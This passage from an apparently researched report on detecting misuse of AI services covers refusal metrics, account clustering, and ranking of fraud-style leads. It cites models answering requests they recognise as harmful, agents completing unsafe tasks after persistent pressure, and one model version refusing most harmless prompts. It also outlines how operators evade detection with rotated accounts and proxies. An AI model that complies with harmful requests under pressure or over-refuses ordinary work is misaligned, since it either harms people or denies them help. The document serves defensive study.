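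Providers should record refusals directly rather than subtract harmful answers from the total, because some answers are neither harmful nor refusals. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna gave harmful answers to 2.7% of direct prompts and explicitly refused 46%, so about half of its answers were neither. Some answers are harmless only because the model failed. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi from small models. Only 40% were real refusals, and in about half, the model had objected to the language or produced nothing usable. Larger models did much better, but a provider that serves many languages should still check in each one whether harmless answers are real refusals.

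### Harmful requests that models answer

Models also answer requests that they would classify as harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, measured this while testing misuse detectors in January and February 2025. They collected 990 direct prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, with 30 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories. They made more than 5,000 disguised versions by encoding the text, wrapping it in a story or role, or having another model rewrite it repeatedly.

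The study compared five specialised detectors with general-purpose models given a short instruction to output 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The table shows six of the eleven results.

| System | Direct harmful prompts caught | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
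| NeMo (specialised) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera (specialised) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The study's own table appears to have the first two headings swapped, since its text and its breakdown by category match the order used here.)

LLM Guard recognised familiar ways of disguising harmful requests but caught almost none that were worded plainly. The general-purpose models were better overall, though weaker on disinformation, the category closest to influence operations. GPT-4 caught 70% of the disinformation prompts, and the best model, Grok 2, caught 80%.

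Mariaccia and colleagues classified some prompts as harmful, then checked whether models refused them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of them, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A record limited to refusals would omit these answered requests, even though they are the ones where the user got help.

The study is limited because it used single text messages, GPT-4 may have benefited from having done the first round of labelling, and the study could not test the companies' in-house monitors. The models are now old, but newer measurements still show a gap. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested models whose weights anyone can download and found that the gap depended heavily on the subject. The models recognised the harm but gave guidance anyway in 4% of cases about trafficking, 14% about elections and 79% about surveillance.

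In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent the same request in a new conversation. Of about 900 requests, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 60 that it had predicted it would refuse, and GPT-5.2 answered 45. Many of the 900 were harmless, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier percentages.

A provider can see the gap by running a classifier on every request, whether or not the model refuses it, and storing the classifier's result next to the outcome. Requests that the classifier marked as harmful but the model answered deserve at least as much attention as refusals.

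### What distorts the numbers

A model update can change the refusal rate even when users behave as before, just as Anthropic's retrained biology classifier did. Weidener and colleagues gave identical prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused 32.9% and 33.3% of the harmless prompts, and version 4.7 refused 76.6%. All three refused every prompt in the riskiest group, so the newest version's extra refusals didn't catch any more of those requests. Updates can also lower the rate. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more.

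The remedy is for the provider to run a fixed set of test prompts on every new version and at regular intervals in between. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides a public example for biology, with 398 prompts that models should refuse for general users, 144 that they should answer, and a tracker that follows models over time. Each prompt needs several runs, because the same model may refuse it once and answer it the next time.

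The test prompts need to be run regularly because the refusal rate can change without a new version. In some of Kireyev's largest logs, the refusal rate tripled during the collection period, even though almost every conversation in each log came from a single version. If the results on the test prompts stay the same during such a rise, the users or their requests have probably changed.

Automatic retries also distort refusal counts. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, may resend a refused request until someone stops it. Anthropic warns that a conversation will keep producing refusals if the refused message stays in it. One task can therefore leave hundreds of refusals. The provider can give all attempts at the same request a shared ID, count them as one episode, and record the number of attempts in a separate field.

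The record should also count accounts. One of Kireyev's datasets had 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users, and an effect that looked statistically clear disappeared once the analysis allowed for repeat users.

Fallback models can lower the refusal count as well as raise it. After a model declines a request, Anthropic's system may send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The first model never receives those turns, so it cannot refuse them. The record should therefore name both the model the user requested and the one that answered.

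Finally, one account may serve thousands of people, for example when a company builds a chatbot on a provider's model. OpenAI's *safety checks* page recommends, but does not require, that developers send a stable, scrambled identifier for each end user. If suspicious cybersecurity activity exceeds a threshold, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation that has not sent these identifiers, but if the organisation has sent them, OpenAI can suspend just the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

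Developers assign the identifiers, so a dishonest reseller could give one person many identifiers or have many people share one. The identifiers work well for honest customers. For the others, the provider can at least compare refusals per thousand requests instead of raw totals.

### Why answered requests belong in the record

What happens after a refusal is often more informative than the refusal. A user who rewords a refused request and then succeeds has obtained help with an aim that the first version revealed. In Anthropic's Malaysian case, for example, the refusals alone would not have shown how much of the election platform Claude helped to build.

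*BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that first refused an unsafe request later completed it under continued pressure. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. For the latter two models, a provider that stopped recording at the refusal would wrongly count about half of these attempts as failures.

But persistence does not prove misuse. Kireyev found that for about half the models he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, though, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. The logs came from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, many of whom were probably just curious. Rewording is stronger evidence of misuse when it continues for days or follows the same pattern across several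 accounts.

The provider also needs a random sample of the requests that no safeguard flagged, because only this part of the record can show what the safeguards miss. Suppose that in one month a provider confirms 4,000 harmful requests among those it flagged, and 20 million requests remain unflagged. Reviewers check a random 20,000 of the unflagged requests and find six harmful ones. At that rate, the safeguards missed about 6,000 harmful requests and caught roughly 40% of all the harmful requests. Because the estimate rests on only six cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 65%.

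Sampling sensitive subjects more heavily would narrow that range, provided the record includes each request's chance of selection so that analysts can correct for the uneven sampling. Even a large sample would omit customers whose agreements say the provider stores none of their requests, and a reviewer who reads requests one at a time will not recognise a campaign whose individual requests look harmless.

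### When refusals double overnight

Suppose a provider counts a refused request and its retries as one refusal. Its cybersecurity refusals rise from 2,000 on Monday to 4,000 on Tuesday, while cybersecurity requests stay at 100,000 a day. A new model version that went live overnight could explain the rise, but so could a campaign that began at the same time.

The provider first runs its fixed test prompts and finds that the new version refuses more of them. The update therefore caused at least part of the rise, but test prompts differ from what users really ask, so they don't show how much. The provider then takes a random 10,000 of Monday's requests, including those the old version answered, and runs them on the new version. The new version refuses 370, where the old one had refused 200. At that rate, it would have refused about 3,700 of Monday's requests, so most of the rise would have happened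 even if no user had changed anything.

That leaves 300 refusals unexplained. The estimate of 3,700 could easily be off by 370 either way, so the totals cannot show whether a campaign exists. The provider has to look at who received the refusals. An update usually affects many established accounts with varied requests. But 260 of Tuesday's refusals went to 35 accounts, all less than a week old, and the summaries of those refusals describe attempts to break into the same unusual model of router. The provider runs these requests on the old version, which also refuses nearly all of them. The update does not explain these refusals, so the 35 accounts are worth investigating.

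If there had been no update and the test results had stayed the same, how the refusals were spread across accounts would have mattered even more. A rise concentrated in a few new accounts would suggest a campaign, while a rise across thousands of established accounts would more likely have an innocent cause, such as a newly published software flaw that led many engineers to ask the same question.

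## Linking accounts and requests into one campaign

The 35 new accounts that asked about the same router could belong to one attacker or to 35 engineers who read the same security bulletin. To find out, the provider looks for links, meaning evidence that the same actor runs two accounts, and groups linked accounts into clusters. It can compare what the accounts ask for, as well as account data such as payment cards, devices, network addresses and sign-up times.

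Similar requests and a shared payment card are stronger evidence together than separately, because an innocent explanation for both is harder to find. Strangers may copy the same template, so similar requests suggest a common aim but not a common sender. A shared card suggests a common owner, but that owner may be a family or a small business, and sharing a card is not itself a sign of misuse. For customers with a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store requests and has only the account data.

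### Grouping requests by content

Clio, the Anthropic system that found the keyword network, starts by recording several attributes of each conversation. A simple program counts the turns, and a language model identifies the language and summarizes the user's request in at most two sentences. The model's instructions are to leave out names and other proper nouns but to be specific about harmful requests. One sample summary in those instructions describes a user who asked how to make anthrax and got a refusal.

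Another model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps.

To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 summaries from it and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a title and description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. Claude also arranges the thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad subjects at the top. Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a map and colour it by any attribute, including the share of refusals. A cluster with a harmless-sounding subject but many refusals would stand out.

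Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. At that price, a service with 100 million conversations a day would spend about $49,000 a day to process them all, although a random sample is enough for many purposes.

A test of the whole process used 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, which is more relevant to detecting misuse, it put 84% in the correct category. The test itself may explain part of the drop, since Claude was evasive when it wrote the harmful conversations and some of the categories overlapped.

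Clio has four privacy checks. The model that writes the summaries leaves out private details, and the system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. The model that names the clusters also leaves out private details, and a final model deletes any cluster whose description still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 conversations, using a model to judge whether a text could identify a person or a small group. About 10% of the raw conversations contained identifying information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The judging model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

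These results do not fully apply to searches for misuse, where Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the last check, and lets a small number of authorised employees trace the results back to accounts. It has good reason to do so, because a minimum size would hide a campaign run through a handful of accounts, and investigators could not tell which accounts were behind an anonymous cluster.

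Besides the keyword network and the accounts with the identical role-play prompt, Clio uncovered several accounts reselling access to Claude. Several of the networks varied the format of their requests enough that a simple search for identical text would miss them, but Clio grouped the requests because they had the same meaning.

However, grouping by meaning can miss a small campaign. The cost estimate assumes clusters of about 100 conversations, so the twelve requests for comments about a harbour would probably end up in a larger cluster about public comments on building projects, whose title would not mention the harbour. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because knowing it would help outsiders work out how small a campaign must be to avoid forming its own cluster. A two-sentence summary would also lose the best evidence in the harbour case, the misspelt fourth heading. A provider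 should therefore compare the wording of prompts directly as well as grouping them by meaning.

Clio can also start from a filtered set of conversations. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations related to US politics and ran Clio on those. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited. A provider could select refused requests in the same way, along with answered requests on the same subjects.

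Researchers outside the AI companies have since used a similar method to study coordinated accounts on the social network X (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*). They grouped posts by their embeddings, had Claude Haiku 4.5 name the groups and merge the names into nine categories, and then had it classify individual wordings. Two people checked a sample. Where the two agreed, they confirmed all 16 of the model's "sexual solicitation" labels but only 14 of its 45 "illegal material" labels. Most of the other 31 were adult pornography. Investigators therefore need to read the requests in a cluster to confirm an alarming label.

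### Weighing the links between accounts

Account data can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each account and a line between any two accounts that share something. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general method for building such graphs from any trace of behaviour that accounts share. For an AI provider, this could be a payment card, a device, an address, a sign-up time or a prompt template.

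Some of these traces are much stronger evidence than others. One way to weight a shared trace is log10(1/p), where p is the chance that two unrelated accounts share it. If one unrelated pair in ten million shares a payment card, a shared card has a weight of 7. Adding the weights of several traces is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, which is correct as long as the traces are independent.

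The provider then needs a threshold above which it treats two accounts as linked. The threshold has to be high because there are so many pairs. One million accounts form about 5 × 10^11 pairs. At a threshold of 6, about one unrelated pair in a million would pass by coincidence, producing about 500,000 false links. At a threshold of 12, the expected number of false links is about 0.5.

Suppose the provider compares three invented accounts, A, B and C.

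| Signal | Weight | Shared by A and B | Shared by A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 7 | Yes | No |
| Rare prompt template | 6 | Yes | No |
| Sign-up hour | 3 | No | Yes |
| Mail domain | 2 | No | Yes |
| VPN address | 2 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 13 | 7 |

(A VPN is a service that hides a user's own network address behind one of its own. B and C share nothing.)

With a threshold of 12, the provider links A and B but not C. Neither the card nor the template would have been enough alone, so the provider needed both content and account data. With a threshold of 6, it would have linked C too.

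The high threshold can also make the provider miss real campaigns. The twelve harbour accounts share a rare template, but if each has its own card and address, their links have a weight of only 6. The provider would miss them if it compared all one million accounts.

Refusals can reduce the number of accounts to compare. If 1,000 accounts received a refusal for impersonation that week, they form about 500,000 pairs, and a threshold of 6 would produce about 0.5 false links. Within this group, a link of 6 is as convincing as a link of 12 among all the accounts. The provider must estimate p again for the group, because people who ask for similar things are more likely to use the same template innocently.

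The weight should also depend on exactly what the accounts share. An obscure mail domain is much better evidence than Gmail. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) found that most of the malicious Facebook and Instagram accounts they examined used a few big mail providers, and concluded that the domain alone was not a reliable sign. The value of a shared network address varies just as much. Most of the addresses from which users logged in to Facebook on one day had fewer than 100 users each, but a few had more than 100,000. A single address with 100,000 users would connect about five billion pairs of users.

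Even a reliable link shows only that two accounts belong together, not that they are doing anything wrong. When LinkedIn looked for fake accounts, it first grouped accounts that shared characteristics and then scored each group as benign or malicious, according to @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016).

### How strangers end up in one cluster

Adding weights exaggerates the evidence when several signals have the same cause. Suppose 20 people attend a workshop on writing to local councils. They all sign up in the same hour, through the organiser's VPN, with addresses on the organiser's mail domain, and paste in the template from the handout. Any two of them share signals with a total weight of 13, the same as A and B.

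If the signals were independent, the provider would expect about 0.05 pairs among a million accounts to share all four. But a workshop of 20 people contains 190 pairs, so 26 such workshops would produce 4,940. At that frequency, the four signals together should have a weight of about 8 instead of 13. The provider can correct for this by counting how often ordinary accounts share the whole combination, or by counting signals with an obvious common cause only once.

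Cao and colleagues grouped accounts by single linkage, which merges two groups as soon as an account in one is similar enough to an account in the other. The rule is fast enough for a network the size of Facebook, but one mistaken link can merge two large groups. In the example with a threshold of 6, B and C would be in the same cluster despite having nothing in common. An analyst can test a cluster by removing one account or one shared signal at a time. If the cluster splits when a particular address is removed, that address may belong to a popular VPN or a reseller.

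Resellers are probably the most troublesome source of false links, because their account data can be accurate and still misleading. Anthropic investigated an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had produced the grant application in about an hour. The account data had suggested a single covert operator, because someone had created the account from a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and its logins came through proxies (relay computers) that a banned group of accounts had also used.

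The link between this account and the banned group may well have been real, since the same reseller could have run both. But it didn't show whether the person who wrote the application had any connection with the other customers. To tell the customers apart, an analyst has to go back to the content and look for differences in language, subject, template and working hours within the account.

Some people whose requests reach a provider this way do not know they are using its model. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, was secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about an individual, believing Kimi would analyse it. An analyst who treated everything from Moonshot's accounts as Moonshot's own work would have accused the company of running the surveillance.

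Social networks have had a similar problem. DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018) examined five services that customers paid to increase their popularity on Instagram. Accounts may behave alike because they use the same service, even if their owners have never met.

Once a provider has identified a reseller's proxies, it can still link the accounts that use them, but only as accounts with a common supplier. It needs other evidence to link them to a common campaign.

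### Accounts that act in step

Timing can link accounts that share no payment card or address. Someone who sells fake Facebook likes needs many accounts to like each customer's page. Accounts are hard to get, so the seller reuses them. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system Facebook used to detect the resulting pattern, called lockstep behaviour, in which the same accounts like the same pages at around the same time.

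CopyCatch looks for at least n accounts that like the same m pages, where all the likes for any one page fall within a short period. The periods for different pages can be months apart, so waiting between customers doesn't help a seller of likes avoid detection. A looser version lets each account miss some of the pages.

Beutel and colleagues illustrated the effect with limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. A seller with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four pages without completing the pattern. On each additional page, the seller could use only 19 accounts a week. Facebook could never limit individual users so strictly, because many honest people like more than five pages.

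Investigators examined 22 randomly chosen clusters and found that the likes in every one came from deceit. Only five clusters consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had generated the likes in 13, and the other four involved malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Most of the clusters therefore probably contained real people's accounts that someone else was misusing. Facebook removed some of the recent likes and stopped the accounts from liking pages for a month instead of banning them. AI providers have the same reason for caution, because attackers also use access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

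SynchroTrap, the system that Cao and colleagues built for Facebook and Instagram, covers more types of behaviour, including logins and photo uploads. It counts two actions as a match if they involve the same network address or the same target and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions they performed, counting each matched pair as one. If each account performed ten actions in a week and eight of them matched, there were 12 distinct actions, and the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

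In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's other defences had missed about 1.9 million of those accounts. Facebook's security specialists checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious.

That precision came partly from ignoring small clusters. Facebook set the minimum at about 200 accounts because almost all the accounts in clusters above that size turned out to be malicious. With the same minimum, an AI provider would miss the twelve harbour accounts and the 35 that asked about the router. Facebook could tolerate missing small clusters because a seller of likes needs many accounts, but someone with only a few accounts can use a language model to write a great deal of propaganda.

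Timing may also be weaker evidence for an AI provider. Likes have to appear together to make a page look popular, whereas someone who uses a model to write posts can prepare them weeks before publication. An operator who rotates accounts to avoid usage limits may use only one at a time, so the accounts' requests never coincide. The provider could instead look for cases where one account stops and another soon continues the same work.

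Sometimes the timing is visible only in what a campaign publishes. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination in the French agency's network of fake news sites when the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, each in a tone suited to a different region.

Ichikawa and colleagues relied on repeated wording instead of timing. They studied posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X had classified as Japanese, and found many accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese. They counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts. They found 734,173 such accounts, with about 495 million posts.

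Before comparing the posts, the researchers removed emoji, links, usernames and spaces, and standardized other small variations. The most common text appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before the clean-up. A provider that compares prompts should do the same, because otherwise a changed name or an extra space will hide a shared template.

X had suspended 96.8% of the coordinated accounts by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22.0% in a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. This supports the method, though X does not publish its reasons for suspending accounts. The coordinated accounts also appear to have been registered in bulk, with a median gap of 8.9 seconds between one sign-up and the next. Half of them were created in the last 237 days of the study, and those would have been almost a minute apart if evenly spaced. However, X is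 so large that strangers also sign up within seconds of each other, so a short gap is weak evidence that any two particular accounts are linked.

Only 0.038% of the coordinated posts made political claims, while about 23% offered ways to make money. A large, well-linked cluster found by an AI provider may also turn out to be spam.

The method cannot find campaigns in which an AI varies the wording of every post. An AI provider can find those more easily than X can, because it sees both the instructions and the output. A thousand different comments may come from one prompt template filled in with different names. Operators can also vary their prompts, but many have had little reason to, since only the provider sees them.

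### The fleets in Anthropic's report

The Bangladeshi operation that published fake news in favour of the Awami League used a fixed template of this kind. According to Anthropic, one person in Gaibandha District rotated through the 29 accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. The hundred or so identical batches averaged only three or four per account, so a reviewer looking at one account would have seen a small producer of partisan news. Together, the accounts were used to produce a stream of videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural viewers who had trouble reading.

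Anthropic does not explain how it linked the 29 accounts, but the identical batches would have been an obvious way. After banning the accounts, it expected the operator to return with new ones and built detection around the operation's behaviour. A new email address and payment card would not change the format of the requests. The operator could also change the format, but would have to adjust the program, which depended on fixed batches.

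Anthropic found much larger fleets of accounts engaged in illicit distillation, the covert, large-scale collection of a model's answers to train another model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, which develops the Qwen models.

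The number of accounts in a campaign determines how busy each one looks. The averages in this table come from dividing Anthropic's figures, on the assumption that the accounts shared the work equally.

| Company, according to Anthropic | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges or requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
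| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | About 860 |

A limit on each account's use might catch the accounts attributed to Zhipu and Alibaba, but it would not catch those attributed to Moonshot and Xiaomi, because plenty of honest users also send 13 requests a day. To find those accounts, a provider has to link them to one another.

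The people behind the Alibaba campaign tried to keep their accounts from being linked. Their main pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home connections. These measures remove the strongest links between accounts, because each account can have its own email address, card and apparent location. But the content of the requests still connected the accounts, because every request in the campaign's collection system contained the same added instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer.

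### Why Anthropic attributes activity before it bans accounts

When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool, so the ban hardly interrupted the operators' work. It may have shown them that Anthropic had connected the banned accounts.

Where possible, Anthropic therefore prefers to attribute suspicious activity to a particular organisation and then act against everything it can connect to that organisation, rather than ban proxy accounts one at a time. If investigators already know about a reserve pool of accounts, they can close it together with the main one. They can also recognise the organisation's methods when it returns with new accounts.

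The disadvantage of waiting is that the campaign can continue during the investigation. Waiting makes sense when the harm builds up gradually but is much harder to justify when a single answer could be dangerous. Anthropic does not always wait. Once it is confident that a set of requests belongs to an illicit distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.

Resellers also complicate attribution. Several companies used the same proxy services, so some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing all the activity on those accounts to Alibaba would have blamed it for its competitors' requests. The provider has to attribute individual requests instead, based on their content.

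According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently so that MiniMax could collect the exchanges for training. MiniMax controlled the service, by Anthropic's account, but the customers were unrelated people who wrote requests for their own purposes. In a case like this, a provider can reasonably close all of the reseller's accounts without treating each customer as part of a campaign.

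Outsiders cannot check most of these attributions. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify proxy networks, but it does not publish the evidence that connects a given pool of accounts to a given company. It also competes with the companies it names. Its high confidence may be justified, since operators often reveal a good deal about themselves in their requests. But naming a company requires more evidence than showing that 5,000 accounts belong together, which is all a provider needs to establish to stop them.

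## Ranking leads when campaigns are rare: methods from fraud detection

Linking accounts can produce far more clusters than a provider's investigators have time to review, and most of the clusters will be innocent. The provider has to rank them so that investigators start with those most likely to be campaigns or to cause serious harm. Banks, lenders and payment companies have the same problem with fraud, and researchers have published many more figures about it than AI companies have about misuse.

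### How rare campaigns make most leads false

Suppose a provider has 50 million accounts, of which 2,000 belong to campaigns. The base rate is 0.004%. In one month, a million accounts receive at least one refusal, including 800 of the campaign accounts. (All these figures are invented.)

Campaign accounts are 20 times as likely as the average account to receive a refusal (40% against 2%), so a refusal is evidence that an account belongs to a campaign. But only 800 of the million accounts with a refusal belong to campaigns, a precision of 0.08%, or one account in 1,250. Investigators who read 100 of these accounts a day would find a campaign account about every twelve days and need 27 years to read them all.

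The provider then looks for a rare prompt template that several accounts share. Half of the 800 campaign accounts use it, and so do 0.01% of the other 999,200 accounts with a refusal. That leaves 400 campaign accounts and about 100 innocent ones.

| Accounts selected | Number | In campaigns | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.004% | 100% |
| With a refusal | 1,000,000 | 800 | 0.08% | 40% |
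| With the rare template, refused or not | About 6,000 | 1,000 | 17% | 50% |
| With a refusal and the rare template | About 500 | 400 | 80% | 20% |
| With a refusal and a template popular on forums | About 1,400 | 400 | 29% | 20% |

The third row assumes that the template is equally common among accounts without a refusal. In that case, also requiring a refusal raises precision from 17% to 80% but misses 600 of the 1,000 campaign accounts that the template alone would find. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many accounts the investigators can read. At 100 a day, they would need five days for the shorter list and 60 for the longer one.

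Multiplying odds gives the same result. Among accounts with a refusal, the odds that an account belongs to a campaign are 1 to 1,249. The template is 5,000 times as common in campaign accounts as in the others (50% against 0.01%), so for an account with the template, the odds rise to 5,000 to 1,249, which is about 4 to 1, or 80%.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that only 0.01% of innocent users use the template. If somebody posts it on a popular forum and 0.1% of innocent users adopt it, the number of innocent accounts on the list rises from 100 to 1,000, and precision falls to 29% even though the campaigns haven't changed. A provider therefore needs to keep measuring how common each signal is among ordinary accounts, since a rare template may become common within a couple of months.

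### Choosing how many leads to review

A provider can start setting a threshold by weighing the harm of missing a campaign account against the cost of reviewing an innocent one. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a campaign, B the value of catching a campaign account, and c the cost of a review. A review is worthwhile if p × B is greater than c. If catching a campaign account is worth 50 reviews, the provider should review accounts for which p is above 2%. Accounts with only a refusal are far below that threshold, while accounts that also share the template are well above it, even after the template has spread to forums.

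Bans need a much higher threshold because a mistake harms an innocent user. If the provider considers a wrongful ban nine times as bad as leaving a campaign account open, it should ban only when p exceeds 90%. The list with 80% precision is therefore well worth investigating, but the provider should not automatically ban the accounts on it.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a system that approves payments with a risk score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. Approving a fraud and blocking an honest customer have different costs, so each has its own limit on how often it may happen. If the evidence does not show that an automatic decision stays within its limit, an analyst decides instead. An AI provider could use the same scheme to decide which accounts to leave alone, which to investigate, and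 which to restrict immediately.

In practice, the number of investigators often matters more than the calculated threshold. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied more than 75 million online card payments in Europe, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, so they judged each model mainly by how many of its 100 top-ranked cards were fraudulent. They counted cards rather than payments because an investigator who looks into one suspicious payment also checks the card's other recent payments.

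Their measure also adjusts for days with little fraud. If 40 of the 100 cards are fraudulent, precision is 40%. But if there were only 50 fraudulent cards in total that day, even a perfect ranking would have reached only 50%, so the model achieved 80% of what was possible. A provider that judged its ranking by precision alone could mistake a month with few campaigns for a decline in the ranking's quality.

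Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that too many false alarms may also lead investigators to ignore alerts. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) gives "alarm fatigue" as a reason to keep precision high. It also recommends grouping related cases into one investigation, which reduces the number of investigations and gives the investigator more context.

### Ranking clusters instead of accounts

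He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, show how much time grouping can save. They work at Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, where fraudsters had registered thousands of fake passenger accounts and used discount codes to pay for trips with drivers who were in on the scheme. He and Loh treated the use of a discount as a warning sign. More than 20,000 passengers used one on a single day, but only about 16% of them were confirmed fraudsters, since honest passengers use discounts too.

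He and Loh then grouped the passengers by driver. An ordinary driver has some passengers with discounts and some without, while almost all of a dishonest driver's passengers may have discounts. Ranking drivers by how far they exceeded the normal share of discounted passengers produced 59 alerts, which an analyst could plausibly review in a day, unlike a list of 20,000 passengers. The alerts covered 3,196 passengers, of whom 2,994 were confirmed fraudsters, a precision of 93.7%.

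An AI provider could rank clusters by their share of accounts with a refusal. Raw shares would put tiny clusters at the top, because two accounts can easily both have a refusal by chance. To correct for this, He and Loh add imaginary observations at the average rate to every group. If s of a cluster's t accounts have a refusal, p is the share among all accounts, and M is the average cluster size, the adjusted share is (s + M × p) / (t + M). The score is the difference between the adjusted share and p, divided by √(p(1 − p) / t), which measures how much the share in a cluster of that size would vary by chance.

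In this invented example, 2% of all accounts have a refusal, and the average cluster contains 20 accounts.

| Cluster | Accounts | With a refusal | Raw share | Adjusted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 100% | 10.9% | 0.9 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 40% | 21.0% | 6.1 |
| C | 200 | 10 | 5% | 4.7% | 2.8 |

Ranking by raw share would put A first, and ranking by number of refusals would put C first. The score puts B first, which is probably right because eight refusals among 20 accounts are hard to explain by chance, while A has only two accounts and C is not far above average.

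The score can rank clusters but is not a probability, because the formula treats accounts as independent, and those in a cluster may share an owner, a template or faulty software. He and Loh therefore set their threshold from experience. During more than 30 days without an attack, no driver or merchant scored above about 30, so they recommend 40. An AI provider would find this harder to do, because it seldom knows which months were free of campaigns.

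The correction also lowers the scores of small clusters by design. Since a campaign may need only a few accounts, the provider should probably rank small clusters separately, using stronger evidence such as a shared payment card.

A second case at Grab suggests that a warning sign can be useful even if it has little to do with the offence. Fraudsters used stolen credit cards to top up fake accounts, then spent the money at a few dishonest merchants. He and Loh found the merchants by looking for customers with tampered devices, such as jailbroken phones. The tampering had no direct connection with the stolen cards, but the fraudsters were reusing the same equipment to save money. Similarly, if a campaign's main requests look harmless, occasional refusals across many related accounts could draw attention to the whole cluster. However, only 55.9% of the known fraudsters had a tampered device,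 so the method could not find the rest.

An investigator who concludes that a cluster is a campaign still has to check for bystanders before acting against its members. At Grab, 202 of the 3,196 passengers were not confirmed fraudsters, although they had ridden with suspicious drivers and used discounts.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

To improve a ranking, a provider needs labels, which are records of whether past leads turned out to be campaigns. Lenders lack labels for the applicants they reject, because they never find out whether those people would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is worse for an AI provider, which rarely learns what a refused user intended and, even when the model answers a request, seldom finds out what the user did with the answer.

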